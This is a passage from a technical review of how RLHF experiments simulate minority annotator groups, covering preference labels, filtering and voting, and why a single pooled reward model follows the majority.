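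The comparison shows that the mixtures disagree more than the personas, but it includes no human annotators. It also favours the mixtures, because they draw on ten reward models while the personas all share one, which was trained to score general quality, not to play roles. Some of the extra disagreement may also mean little. In the sample the researchers print, eight models each list five words that rhyme with "cat", and the lists are nearly identical. Ten reward models may rank such answers in ten different ways without the rankings reflecting any preference a person would recognize.

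*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) offers better support because it compares simulated preferences with people's. Detailed personas produced almost the same preferences as personas with no features, and the added detail did not systematically bring the simulated preferences closer to those of the people described.

Zollo and colleagues checked their mixture users against people, using opinion polls. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the users scored 0.839 for the US population, higher than any language model in the original study of those polls. But their scores for Black, white, low-income and high-income respondents were all between 0.83 and 0.84, so the simulated population does not capture what sets any of these groups apart. Ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.81 to 0.83 for the same four groups, so a high score may not require much insight into people.

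### Synthetic populations

Other researchers start from demographics and let a language model infer the preferences. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas from US Census Bureau survey records of individuals. They added personality traits, values and quirks, then used GPT-4 to fill in further details and remove contradictory profiles. Each persona has 200 preference pairs (317,200 in total) on questions that GPT-4 classed as controversial.

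GPT-4 answers a question without seeing the persona, then rewrites the answer to suit the persona. The rewritten answer counts as preferred without the persona choosing between the two. When the researchers had a model play the persona and choose, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

Despite that high figure, *PERSONA*'s labels pose a problem for research on minorities. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if each persona judges only responses written for it, a single reward model can fit everybody. In *PERSONA*, the model could learn to recognize rewritten answers and predict most of the labels without knowing anything about the persona. It would then look as if the groups didn't conflict and the minority wasn't disadvantaged. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by having all 60 simulated users judge the same 1,200 responses. *PERSONA* users could do something similar by pairing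 answers that GPT-4 rewrote for two different personas and asking both personas to choose.

Castricato and colleagues also tested which attributes matter by adding one at a time to small profiles and measuring how much the choices changed. No single attribute dominated. This seems plausible for real people, but it makes minorities hard to define. If age has only a modest influence on a persona's choices, the personas over 65 do not share one preference rule, and an experiment that treats them as a group will average over their different preferences.

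In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün used a larger population to look for groups that training serves badly. Their "10th Village" has 5,000 simulated villagers with ages, incomes, education and personality traits drawn from US statistics. A language model plays each villager and considers ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or having no friends. For each problem, it writes a short reflection, rates how much the problem bothers the villager, and writes a preferred and a rejected option. This yields 50,000 pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B on all the pairs with DPO. A copy of the same model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the answers before and after training matched each villager's preferred option.

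Training helped 0.075 points less with social problems than with financial ones. The regression suggests that answers about money improved by about 0.03 and answers about relationships got worse by almost 0.05. More educated villagers also gained more, but only by 0.0008 points per level of education, or less than 0.01 from the lowest of the nine levels to the highest. With 50,000 observations, even a difference far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

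In Berber and Oğuztüzün's regression table, villagers rated social problems 0.145 points lower on a scale where higher numbers mean more bother. This contradicts the paper's claim that those problems bothered the villagers more in the first place, which is its reason for describing the result for social problems as a compounding disadvantage.

The cause of the gap is also unclear. The experimenters chose the villagers' profiles, but the language model generated their preferences. The model may have written vaguer options for social problems, or the judge may have found them harder to match. The education pattern remained when the judge saw no profile or a random one, so the judge's stereotypes probably don't explain it, though the model that wrote the options could still have introduced it.

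Profiles can be based on better evidence than a language model's guesses. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrieves published social science on a topic and uses it to decide which attributes a persona needs and how those attributes depend on one another. Building the personas costs less than 50 cents per task. Many researchers have been less careful about whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found that 43% targeted an unspecified "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

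### Survey answers

Experimenters can also take preferences from surveys of real people. Wu and Bodhwani list several survey datasets that researchers use, including *GlobalOpinionQA*, which has the distribution of answers in different countries, and *OpinionQA* and *SubPOP*, which allow comparisons between demographic groups. To make a preference pair, an experimenter can treat the question as the prompt and two of its answer options as the responses. If 60% of a group chose the first option and 20% the second, a simulated member prefers the first with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.2)$, or 75%. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of each option's share as that option's gold score.

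Annotators simulated from survey data reflect real groups and the real size of their disagreements, unlike an invented 80/20 split. But choosing "somewhat worried" on a questionnaire is different from choosing between two paragraphs of advice, and the survey contains no ratings of new text the policy writes. The estimates are also least certain for the minorities these experiments are about, because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, narrower categories have fewer respondents.

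### One pair, three kinds of annotator

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the two responses, both invented, are:

- **A:** "Air scatters short wavelengths most (Rayleigh scattering)."
- **B:** "Sunlight is a mix of colors. Air bounces the blue part around the most, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky."

A length rule counts 7 words in A and 24 in B. If shorter is better, it picks A.

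A language model prompted with the elementary-school preference would very likely pick B, and one prompted with the PhD preference would probably pick A. Suppose the model with the elementary-school prompt picks B in 90% of samples when B comes second, but in only 60% when B comes first. Averaging the log odds of these two rates, as Puech and colleagues do across their four arrangements, gives a 79% preference for B.

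A hypothetical example of the mixture has two reward models whose scores are already on a common scale. The first gives response A 0.2 and response B 1.4, and the second gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

| User's weights on the two reward models | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.27 | B, by 1.00 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.685 | B, by 0.10 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.23 | A, by 0.60 |

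A user's choice changes when the weight on the first model falls below 0.4. Users with weights near 0.4 barely care which response they get, and a length rule with hard labels cannot represent that.

The length rule, the PhD preference and the last mixture user all choose A, but for different reasons. If simple explanations are usually longer, as they are here, the elementary-school group will appear to prefer long answers, and a policy may satisfy that group with longer answers that are no simpler. Researchers could detect this by applying a length rule to the same pairs and counting how often it agrees with the prompted model.

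### How to choose

A scoring rule is best for questions about a mechanism, such as whether training on pooled labels makes a policy ignore the smaller group, because the experimenter knows every preference exactly. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, uses a planted population for a similar reason: on real preference data "there is no answer key". Its developers fixed the population's hidden structure before training and then checked whether the model recovered it.

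A prompted language model is riskier for this purpose because it may simulate some people better than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) addresses this problem by allocating part of a limited budget of human labels to the people the model simulates worst. If the model simulated the minority worse in an experiment, that group's labels would be noisier, and the trained policy would serve the group badly even if the algorithm treated both groups alike. A simple precaution is to have the model label some pairs twice for each group, with the order of the responses swapped. If its two labels disagree more often for the minority, noise may explain part of the result.

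Methods that must handle many groups, or people who fall between groups, need to be tested with richer simulators. Two groups with opposite tastes are easy to tell apart, so they are a weak test of a method that sorts annotators into groups. Alongside their simulated students, Puech and colleagues built a purely numerical simulator in which 300 users can come from a few fixed types, from either of two continuous distributions of preferences, or from a population with no shared structure. The unstructured population is a useful control because nothing learned from one user applies to another, so a method that pools information across users should gain nothing and might do harm.

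The simulator of Eldagla and colleagues is a good compromise between a rule and a persona. Each user likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others, and the gold score is a weighted sum of how strongly a response shows each one. The text is varied and the users' preferences overlap, but the experimenter still knows every preference exactly. However, the concept names may not match what is measured. The researchers measure a concept by comparing example texts that a language model wrote to show more or less of it. When they had two language models write examples of "repetition", the measures pointed in partly opposite directions.

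## Making one group scarce in the data

A group can be a minority because it has few annotators, supplies few preference pairs, has unusual preferences, or gets a low score from the trained model. These conditions often but not always occur together, and they call for different remedies.

| Meaning of "minority" | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few annotators | The group's fraction of the people | User ratios from 1:1 to 10:1 in the larger experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues |
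| Few preference pairs | The minority share | The 20% share in their film-review experiment |
| Unusual preferences | The distance from other groups' preferences | The "minority" in their proof |
| Low score | The group's gold score under the trained policy | The "reward minority" in *SharedRep-RLHF* |

### How papers slide between the meanings

Chakraborty and colleagues use three of these meanings in one paper. In their proof, they take the two groups whose preferences are farthest apart and define the minority as the one that is also farther from the remaining groups, regardless of size. Suppose 60% of annotators want short reviews, and two groups of 20% want slightly different kinds of positive review. The large group disagrees with the small ones on 80% and 70% of pairs, and the small ones disagree with each other on 10%. By this definition, the 60% group is the minority, even though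 only 30% of the pooled labels contradict its preferences, compared with 50% and 44% for the two small groups.

The experiments in the same paper have only two groups. The distance between them is the same in both directions, so both fit the definition equally well, and the researchers call the smaller one the minority.

*SharedRep-RLHF* distinguishes the "statistical minority", the smallest group, from the "reward minority", the worst-off group. These are different groups in its dialogue experiment. With a 1% minority share and training aimed at whichever group scored lowest, the small group averaged −0.038 and the large one −0.119. The two minorities also differ in its film review experiment, where the small group averaged 0.590 and the large one 0.445. Each group has its own scoring rule, so a lower score doesn't prove that the large group was less satisfied. But a method that helps the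 lowest-scoring group won't necessarily help the smallest one.

*PAFO* (2026), which trains personalized reward models, uses "minority" for users whose preferences have little support in the data, so they are both unusual and rare. Gopinadh and colleagues use the word for the two groups that the pooled model fits worst, although these groups are as large as the majority.

### Annotators and pairs

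In real data, the number of pairs can vary widely from one annotator to another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. One person can therefore supply as much data as nine typical annotators.

In most simulations the number of annotators hardly matters, because a group's members share one preference. At the 10:1 ratio of Chakraborty and colleagues, the smaller group has at most three training users, who are as informative as 30 would be if they label the same number of pairs. Three real people would bring their own quirks. Survey statisticians estimate the cost with

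$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $m$ is the number from each person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between labels from the same person. If $\rho$ is 0.1, then 2,000 labels from 200 people are worth about 1,050 independent ones. The same number from 20 people are worth about 180.

### Share and count

With 10,000 preference pairs, a 20% minority share gives 2,000 minority pairs and a 1% share gives 100. Moving from 20% to 1% harms the minority in two separate ways, because the model has fewer minority pairs to learn from and those pairs make up a smaller share of the training data.

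One harm is dilution, which affects a reward model fitted to all annotators' pairs. Where the groups disagree, 80% of the labels follow the majority if the minority supplies 20% of the data, and 99% do if it supplies 1%. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because the model only learns the same mixture more precisely.

The other harm is noise, which affects a reward model fitted to the minority's labels alone. For such a model, only the number of minority pairs matters. *SharedRep-RLHF* gives a bound on its error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of pairs from group $u$. With 100 pairs instead of 2,000, the bound is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times larger. An estimate of how often the group prefers the shorter review would likewise have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points with 100 pairs, and up to about 1.1 with 2,000. The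 bound assumes noisy Bradley–Terry labels. When a fixed rule makes every label, errors can fall faster as data grow, so the error with 100 pairs could be more than 4.5 times the error with 2,000.

An experiment that changes the share while keeping the total fixed can't tell these harms apart. Four runs can:

| Run | Minority pairs | Majority pairs | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 20% |
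| B | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| C | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| D | 2,000 | 198,000 | 1% |

From A to B, the minority count stays fixed while the majority grows. The pooled model should serve the minority worse, and the minority's own model shouldn't change. From A to C, the minority's share stays fixed while the total grows. The minority's own model should improve, while the pooled model should still favor the majority's choice on disputed pairs. Run D has plenty of minority data but far more majority data, so separate models should do well and a pooled model should do badly.

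Most experiments compare only runs like B and C. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), a thorough example, studies how training data affect different subgroups. For each attribute, it uses 11 datasets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rises from 0 to 100%, and fits a line to each subgroup's performance. Because the datasets are the same size, a larger share also means more examples, so the slope combines the two effects.

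*SharedRep-RLHF* reports that, with separate reward models, the groups approach parity only when the minority share reaches about 20%. If the models' accuracy depends on the number of minority pairs rather than their share, this threshold applies only to datasets of the same size as the paper's. With one pair for each of IMDb's 25,000 training reviews, 20% is 5,000 pairs. A developer with 500,000 pairs would have 5,000 minority pairs at a 1% share.

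Smaller datasets also mean less training when the batch size and number of epochs are fixed. With the batch size of 512 and five epochs used in *SharedRep-RLHF*, a model fitted to 100 pairs gets 5 updates, and one fitted to 2,000 gets 20. Some of the apparent noise might therefore come from undertraining, so it is better to use the same number of updates for every dataset size.

Extra majority data can also do harm when preferences don't conflict. *Representation Matters* (2021) describes a training set of 16,965 images from several studies, with 7,401 from one study. Removing that study raised accuracy on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905 (1 is perfect). So if run B does worse than run A, conflicting preferences may not be the cause. Repeating both runs with two groups that share one rule would show whether something else is.

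### Who labels real data

A real minority's share of the data can shrink at several stages, starting with recruitment. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and lists who these workers are as an open question. The available figures for the large developers are old and incomplete. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that Anthropic's were largely white.

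Public datasets have better documentation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. These requirements probably make the labels more accurate, but they also exclude beginners, who may want a different kind of explanation.

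For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They tried to balance the sample by gender, politics, age and ethnicity, but it still had too few conservatives, gender minorities and older adults.

### Instructions that hide a preference

A group can be fully represented among the annotators even when the data shows little of what it wants. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analyzed the reasons annotators gave for their choices. About 90% mentioned factors close to the project's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes this to its instructions to focus on substance. An annotator who prefers friendly answers may have labelled dozens of pairs without expressing that preference.

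Projects give annotators different instructions. The 3,603 annotators of Community Alignment could follow their own opinions rather than a rubric. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged responses against written criteria, which the researchers chose partly to limit the effect of cultural and individual differences.

### Filters that remove dissenters

Some developers select annotators by whether they agree with others. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two projects from 2022. OpenAI filtered its annotators on agreement. Anthropic instead chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few people for very poor work. Lodoen and Orchard describe another project that relied on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

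The effect of such a filter depends more on the conflict rate than on the group's size. Suppose the experts share the majority's preferences and the project drops anyone who agrees with the experts on less than 70% of the pairs. If the groups disagree on half of the pairs, every minority annotator fails, whether the group is 1% or 40% of the pool. If they disagree on a quarter, minority annotators who make no mistakes pass.

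Checking whether people agree with themselves is safer in principle, and it does find inconsistencies. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. But this check can also affect groups unequally. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the stronger preferences. A test set built this way would include very little data from a group with mild preferences.

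### Votes

When several people label each pair, developers usually reduce their answers to one. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, criticizes the common practice of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by majority vote.

Majority voting makes a small group's share of the labels much smaller. Suppose 20% of annotators disagree with the rest about a pair, and three people chosen at random label it. The 20% group wins the vote 10.4% of the time. With five people, it wins 5.8% of the time. A 1% group wins a vote among three people 0.03% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs on which all three annotators agree, nearly half of the disputed pairs are dropped, and the 20% group decides 1.5% of those that remain.

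Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate rule with a similar effect. Three to five annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, and the researchers keep the three scores that agree most. If the scores are −2, −2, −1, 2 and 2, the researchers drop the last two, and the pair looks like a clear win for the first response. They also drop pairs on which even the three closest scores differ by more than two points. They report very high agreement between annotators and attribute it partly to this filtering. *Omni-Reward* lost 15% of its samples because its annotators could not agree.

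A group is outvoted only if its members judge differently from the other annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares individual annotators' sentiment labels with the aggregated labels, and finds that agreement does not differ significantly between men and women or between political groups. But *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that aggregated labels reflect white annotators' views better than Black annotators' views, because typical pools include too few Black annotators.

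Ali and colleagues tested how majority voting on labels affects a trained model. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. Training on every rating lowered the model's toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for unanimous ratings only. Part of this difference comes from the amount of data, since requiring unanimity discards most of it. But averaging the ratings, which also leaves one label per response, lowered toxicity by 0.229. The dissenting ratings therefore seem to carry useful information, although lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean the model serves a minority well.

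### What a simple group ratio imitates

An experimenter who sets an 80/20 split imitates recruitment fairly well and the other routes poorly.

| How the data lose a minority | Does a group ratio imitate it? | A closer simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Few members join | Yes, apart from differences between members | Give each member a slightly different version of the group's rule |
| Instructions replace personal preferences | No, because the number of pairs stays the same | Label with a mix of the group's gold score and a rubric, then grade with the gold score alone |
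| Filters remove dissenting annotators | Only the loss of pairs, since the members who remain are the most conventional | Vary the members' preferences and screen them against the majority's rule |
| Votes settle each pair | No, because the group loses mainly the disputed pairs | Draw several annotators for each pair and vote before training |

With three-way voting, an experimenter can also convert a minority's share of annotators into its share of disputed labels. If a fraction $p$ of annotators belongs to the minority, the minority gets $3p^2 - 2p^3$ of those labels. A group needs about 29% of the annotators to keep 20% of the disputed labels, and about 6% to keep 1%. An experiment with a 1% minority share is therefore less extreme than it may look, since three-way voting leaves a group of one annotator in seventeen with the same share of the disputed labels.

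## Why one reward model follows the majority

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. Members of a large group choose A with probability 0.9, and members of a small group choose it with probability 0.1. If the large group supplies 80% of the labels on this pair, the fraction of labels favouring A is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

More generally, let $\eta(u)$ be the share of labels from group $u$, and let $p_u$ be the probability that its members choose $y_1$ over $y_2$. The pooled data then follow the share-weighted average

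$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues show that training a single reward model on everyone's labels pushes it toward this average. For one pair, if the model predicts A with probability $q$, its average loss is $-p^* \log q - (1-p^*)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p^*$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in scores is the log odds of that probability, here $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$.

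| | Probability of choosing A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| Small group | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Pooled reward model | 0.74 | +1.05 |

Nobody in either group has the pooled preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as the preference of a "mythical" user. The small group's labels make the model less confident about A, but A still gets the higher score.

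Training the policy then makes A almost certain when $\beta$ is small. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, the best policy's odds of writing A are $e^{1.05/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, it writes A 74% of the time, which matches the share of pooled labels that favor A. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the odds are more than a billion to one.

A large group's preferred response can still get the lower score if the group's members are nearly indifferent. If they chose A only 55% of the time, the overall average would be 0.46 and B would get the higher score. This can't happen with hard labels, because the higher score goes to the response preferred by whichever group supplies more than half of the labels.

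### From one pair to a whole ranking

If sentiment and brevity are unrelated in the sampled text of the film-review task, the groups agree on the half of the pairs where one review is both shorter and more positive. With hard labels and an 80/20 split, 80% of the labels on the other half favour the more positive review.

A model that judged every pair separately would still reward both qualities, since it would be most confident about reviews that have both. But it would pick the majority's choice in every conflict. It would match the minority only where the groups agree, so its accuracy for the minority would be one minus the conflict rate, which is 50% here and 0% if the groups' preferences are exactly opposed.

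A reward model gives each review one score and uses it in every comparison, so it can't judge each pair separately. In every conflict, the pooled labels favour the more positive review by 80 to 20, whether it is slightly or vastly more positive, and no set of scores can reproduce that. The problem can also arise without hard labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that even when every group follows a Bradley–Terry model, the mixture may not.

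The fitted scores are therefore a compromise across pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that these scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative response to the same prompt.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change to one response's score can't reduce it further. This requires the response's average predicted win rate to equal its actual one:

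$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p^*(y \succ y')\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

For the film reviews, the Borda count has a simple form. Let $S$ be the fraction of sampled reviews that a review beats on sentiment, and $C$ the fraction it beats on conciseness. Then

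$$\text{Borda} = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,C.$$

A review with $S = 0.6$ and $C = 0.9$ gets 0.66, while one with $S = 0.7$ and $C = 0.1$ gets 0.58. The shorter review wins, although 80% of the labels on that pair would favour the other. This happens whenever the shorter review's lead in $C$ is more than four times its deficit in $S$, which is true of about 16% of conflicts. The minority's accuracy is therefore 58%, somewhat better than 50%. The same calculation for other shares gives:

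| Minority share | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 54% | 96% |
| 20% | 58% | 92% |
| 40% | 69% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

One minus the conflict rate is thus a floor in this idealized task, and a very small minority ends up close to it. Exactly opposed groups reach the floor, which for them is 0%. Their $C$ is always $1 - S$, so the Borda count is $0.2 + 0.6\,S$ and the ranking depends only on sentiment.

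Majority voting can also remove the minority's preference from the training labels. If a large panel votes on each pair before training, every disputed label favours the more positive review, so the reward model learns nothing about brevity. Halpern and colleagues note that taking a vote before training replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

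An actual reward model may fall below the floor, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, for some populations, a reward model that is linear in fixed features gives the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. So even agreement between the groups doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, though the theorem doesn't show how often this happens.

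### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues turn the averaging argument into a formal result. They assume a linear reward, $r_\phi(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the response and $\phi$ is the list of weights that training learns. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled preference and $\phi^*_u$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Their Lemma 1 states that

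$$\|\phi^* - \phi^*_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the vector $\psi(x,y)$. The remaining symbol, $\epsilon$, measures how unusual the group is:

$$\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j).$$

Groups $u$ and $j$ are the two whose preferences are farthest apart, and $\epsilon$ is how much farther $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is. The lemma applies to the group the paper calls the minority, which it defines by distance rather than size.

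With two groups, the result is simpler. The only group other than $u$ is $j$ itself, whose distance from itself is zero, so $\epsilon$ is just the distance between the groups. Subtracting $p_u$ from the pooled average gives $p^* - p_u = (1-\eta(u))(p_j - p_u)$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(p^*, p_u) = (1-\eta(u))\,\mathrm{TV}(p_j, p_u).$$

This is exact. In the opening example, the two groups' preferences are 0.8 apart, and the pooled preference is 0.64 away from the small group's and 0.16 away from the large group's. The rest of the lemma shows that a large gap in probability implies a large gap in weights, because a small change in the weights can change a choice probability only a little.

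Theorem 1 carries this over to the policy. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be the usual training objective, reward minus KL penalty, calculated with group $u$'s own reward. The alignment gap is the difference between the best policy for the group, $\pi^*_u$, and the policy trained on the pooled reward:

$$\text{Align-Gap} = F_u(\pi^*_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \;\ge\; K\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u)), \qquad \text{where } K = \frac{\lambda_\psi}{(8 D \beta)^2\, L_\pi}.$$

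The factor $K$ combines several constants. $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the responses' features, and is zero if some change of weights leaves every score the same. $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policies give to any response. Language models give most strings of words extremely low probabilities, so $L_\pi$ is very large and the guaranteed gap may be tiny.

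The theorem also claims more than its proof supports. The appendix shows that the gap is at least a constant times the square of the weight difference, $\|\phi^* - \phi^*_u\|^2$. Inserting Lemma 1 should therefore give

$$\text{Align-Gap} \;\ge\; K\,\epsilon^2\,(1-\eta(u))^2,$$

but the last line of the proof leaves out both squares. Since $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ is at most 1, squaring it weakens the bound. For a 20% minority at a distance of 0.8, the factor falls from 0.64 to 0.41. At a distance of 0.1, it falls from 0.08 to 0.0064. The qualitative conclusion survives, since the bound still rises with the distance and falls with the group's share, but mild disagreement guarantees a much smaller loss than the theorem states.

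An exact formula avoids most of these constants. Because the best policy for group $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_u/\beta}$, a little algebra gives, for each prompt,

$$\text{Align-Gap} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi^*_u\big).$$

In the opening example, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that is equally likely to write A or B, the gap is 1.16 for the small group and 0.10 for the large one, so the small group loses about eleven times as much.

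"Impossibility" here means that no single target fits both groups exactly. If the two groups have different best policies, any single policy falls short for at least one of them. This includes a policy trained with the max–min objective, which can only divide the shortfall differently. The theorem doesn't imply that the minority gets nothing, or that no response could please everyone.

### What happened with GPT-2

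Chakraborty and colleagues offer their 80/20 film-review experiment as evidence for the theorem. GPT-2's reviews were positive but too long, and the researchers concluded that the policy had ignored the minority's preference.

The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because with hard labels a group's best-fitting scores spread apart without limit and $\phi^*_u$ has no finite value. More importantly, averaging alone doesn't predict that a policy will ignore brevity. The pooled score $0.8\,S + 0.2\,C$ still rises as a review gets shorter, and a review can be both short and positive. A policy trained on that score should become more concise than the starting model, though less concise than the minority would like.

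Something else may therefore have contributed. The researchers' max–min training produced short reviews on the same task, so GPT-2 was able to write them. The KL penalty may have played a part. Sentiment makes up most of the pooled reward, so most of the change that the penalty allows in the model may have gone toward sentiment. The reward model may also have learned the preference for short reviews poorly, since only a fifth of the labels depended on length.

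Two more training runs would help distinguish between these explanations. The first would train a policy on the majority's pairs alone, to measure how long the reviews are when the labels don't reward brevity. If the 80/20 policy writes equally long reviews, the minority's labels had no effect on length. The second would use a 50/50 mixture, to test whether more minority labels shorten the reviews. The researchers did vary the ratio in their larger experiments, which used GPT-4 as the annotator, and the reward model became less accurate for the smaller group as its share fell.

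Siththaranjan and colleagues provide a clearer example of averaging, using human labels. Their data came from Anthropic, which had asked annotators to choose the more helpful response in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts and the harmlessness model did so on 3.7%, while the combined model fell between them at 25.1%.

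### How strong preferences get lost

Pooling also discards information about how strongly each group prefers its choice. For example, the large group might mildly prefer A, choosing it with probability 0.65, while the small group chooses A with probability 0.001.

| | Share | Probability of choosing A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 80% | 0.65 | +0.62 |
| Small group | 20% | 0.001 | −6.91 |
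| Average of the groups' scores | | | −0.89 |
| Pooled reward model | | 0.52 | +0.08 |

The average reward is clearly higher for B, but the pooled model scores A higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, a policy that started out equally likely to write A or B would end up writing A 83% of the time.

A single reward model follows the majority because the logistic function flattens out as the difference in scores grows. If the small group's score difference were −2.20 instead of −6.91, its probability of choosing A would be 0.1 and the pooled probability would be 0.54. Making its preference three times as strong lowers the pooled probability by only 0.02, and even an infinitely strong preference would leave it at 0.52. When a group with 80% of the data chooses A more than 62.5% of the time, the pooled probability stays above 0.5 however strongly the other 20% prefer the alternative.

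Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users a little and badly hurts the few who need the grant to afford college.

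Giving more weight to strong preferences has risks too, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. Bradley–Terry scores are also an imperfect measure of how much something matters to a person, because they reflect how consistently the person chooses. Someone might pick the correctly spelled answer 999 times in 1,000 without caring much about spelling. In a simulation, the experimenter decides what the scores mean, so a claim that B is better on average depends on that decision.

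Better training on the same data can't recover the lost information. A population of identical annotators who each choose A 52% of the time would produce unsigned labels that look just like those in the table, but their average reward favours A. No method can distinguish the two populations using only the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove this in general for two or more types of user. They add indifferent users to a population and scale up everyone else's rewards to keep the average the same. As they add more, the labels approach coin flips, but the correct ranking doesn't change.

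Knowing which labels came from the same person can help. An experimenter who simulates groups always has this information, but a method that trains on labels without annotator identities doesn't use it. Hard labels discard even more information, because they record only which response is preferred, not by how much.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average satisfaction this can cost in the worst case. They let each user's utility range from 0 to 1 and use a sharpness setting like the $k$ in the film-review task. If every user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is a population in which the best policy's average utility is at least

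$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

times what the method achieves. This is 1.08 for $k = 1$ and 5.0 for $k = 10$. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when $k$ is large, and limiting the KL divergence can make it far worse still.

Losses in ordinary cases may be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues relabelled about 160,000 pairs from a public dataset using three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and drew the labels with Bradley–Terry noise. A single reward model trained on all the labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on, which should in theory recover the average, raised this to 93.9%. DPO improved by a similar amount, from 67.4% to 71.7%. Because the three types were equally common, the experiment measures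 the effect of losing preference intensity but does not test what happens to a minority.

### Compromise answers and the choice of alternatives

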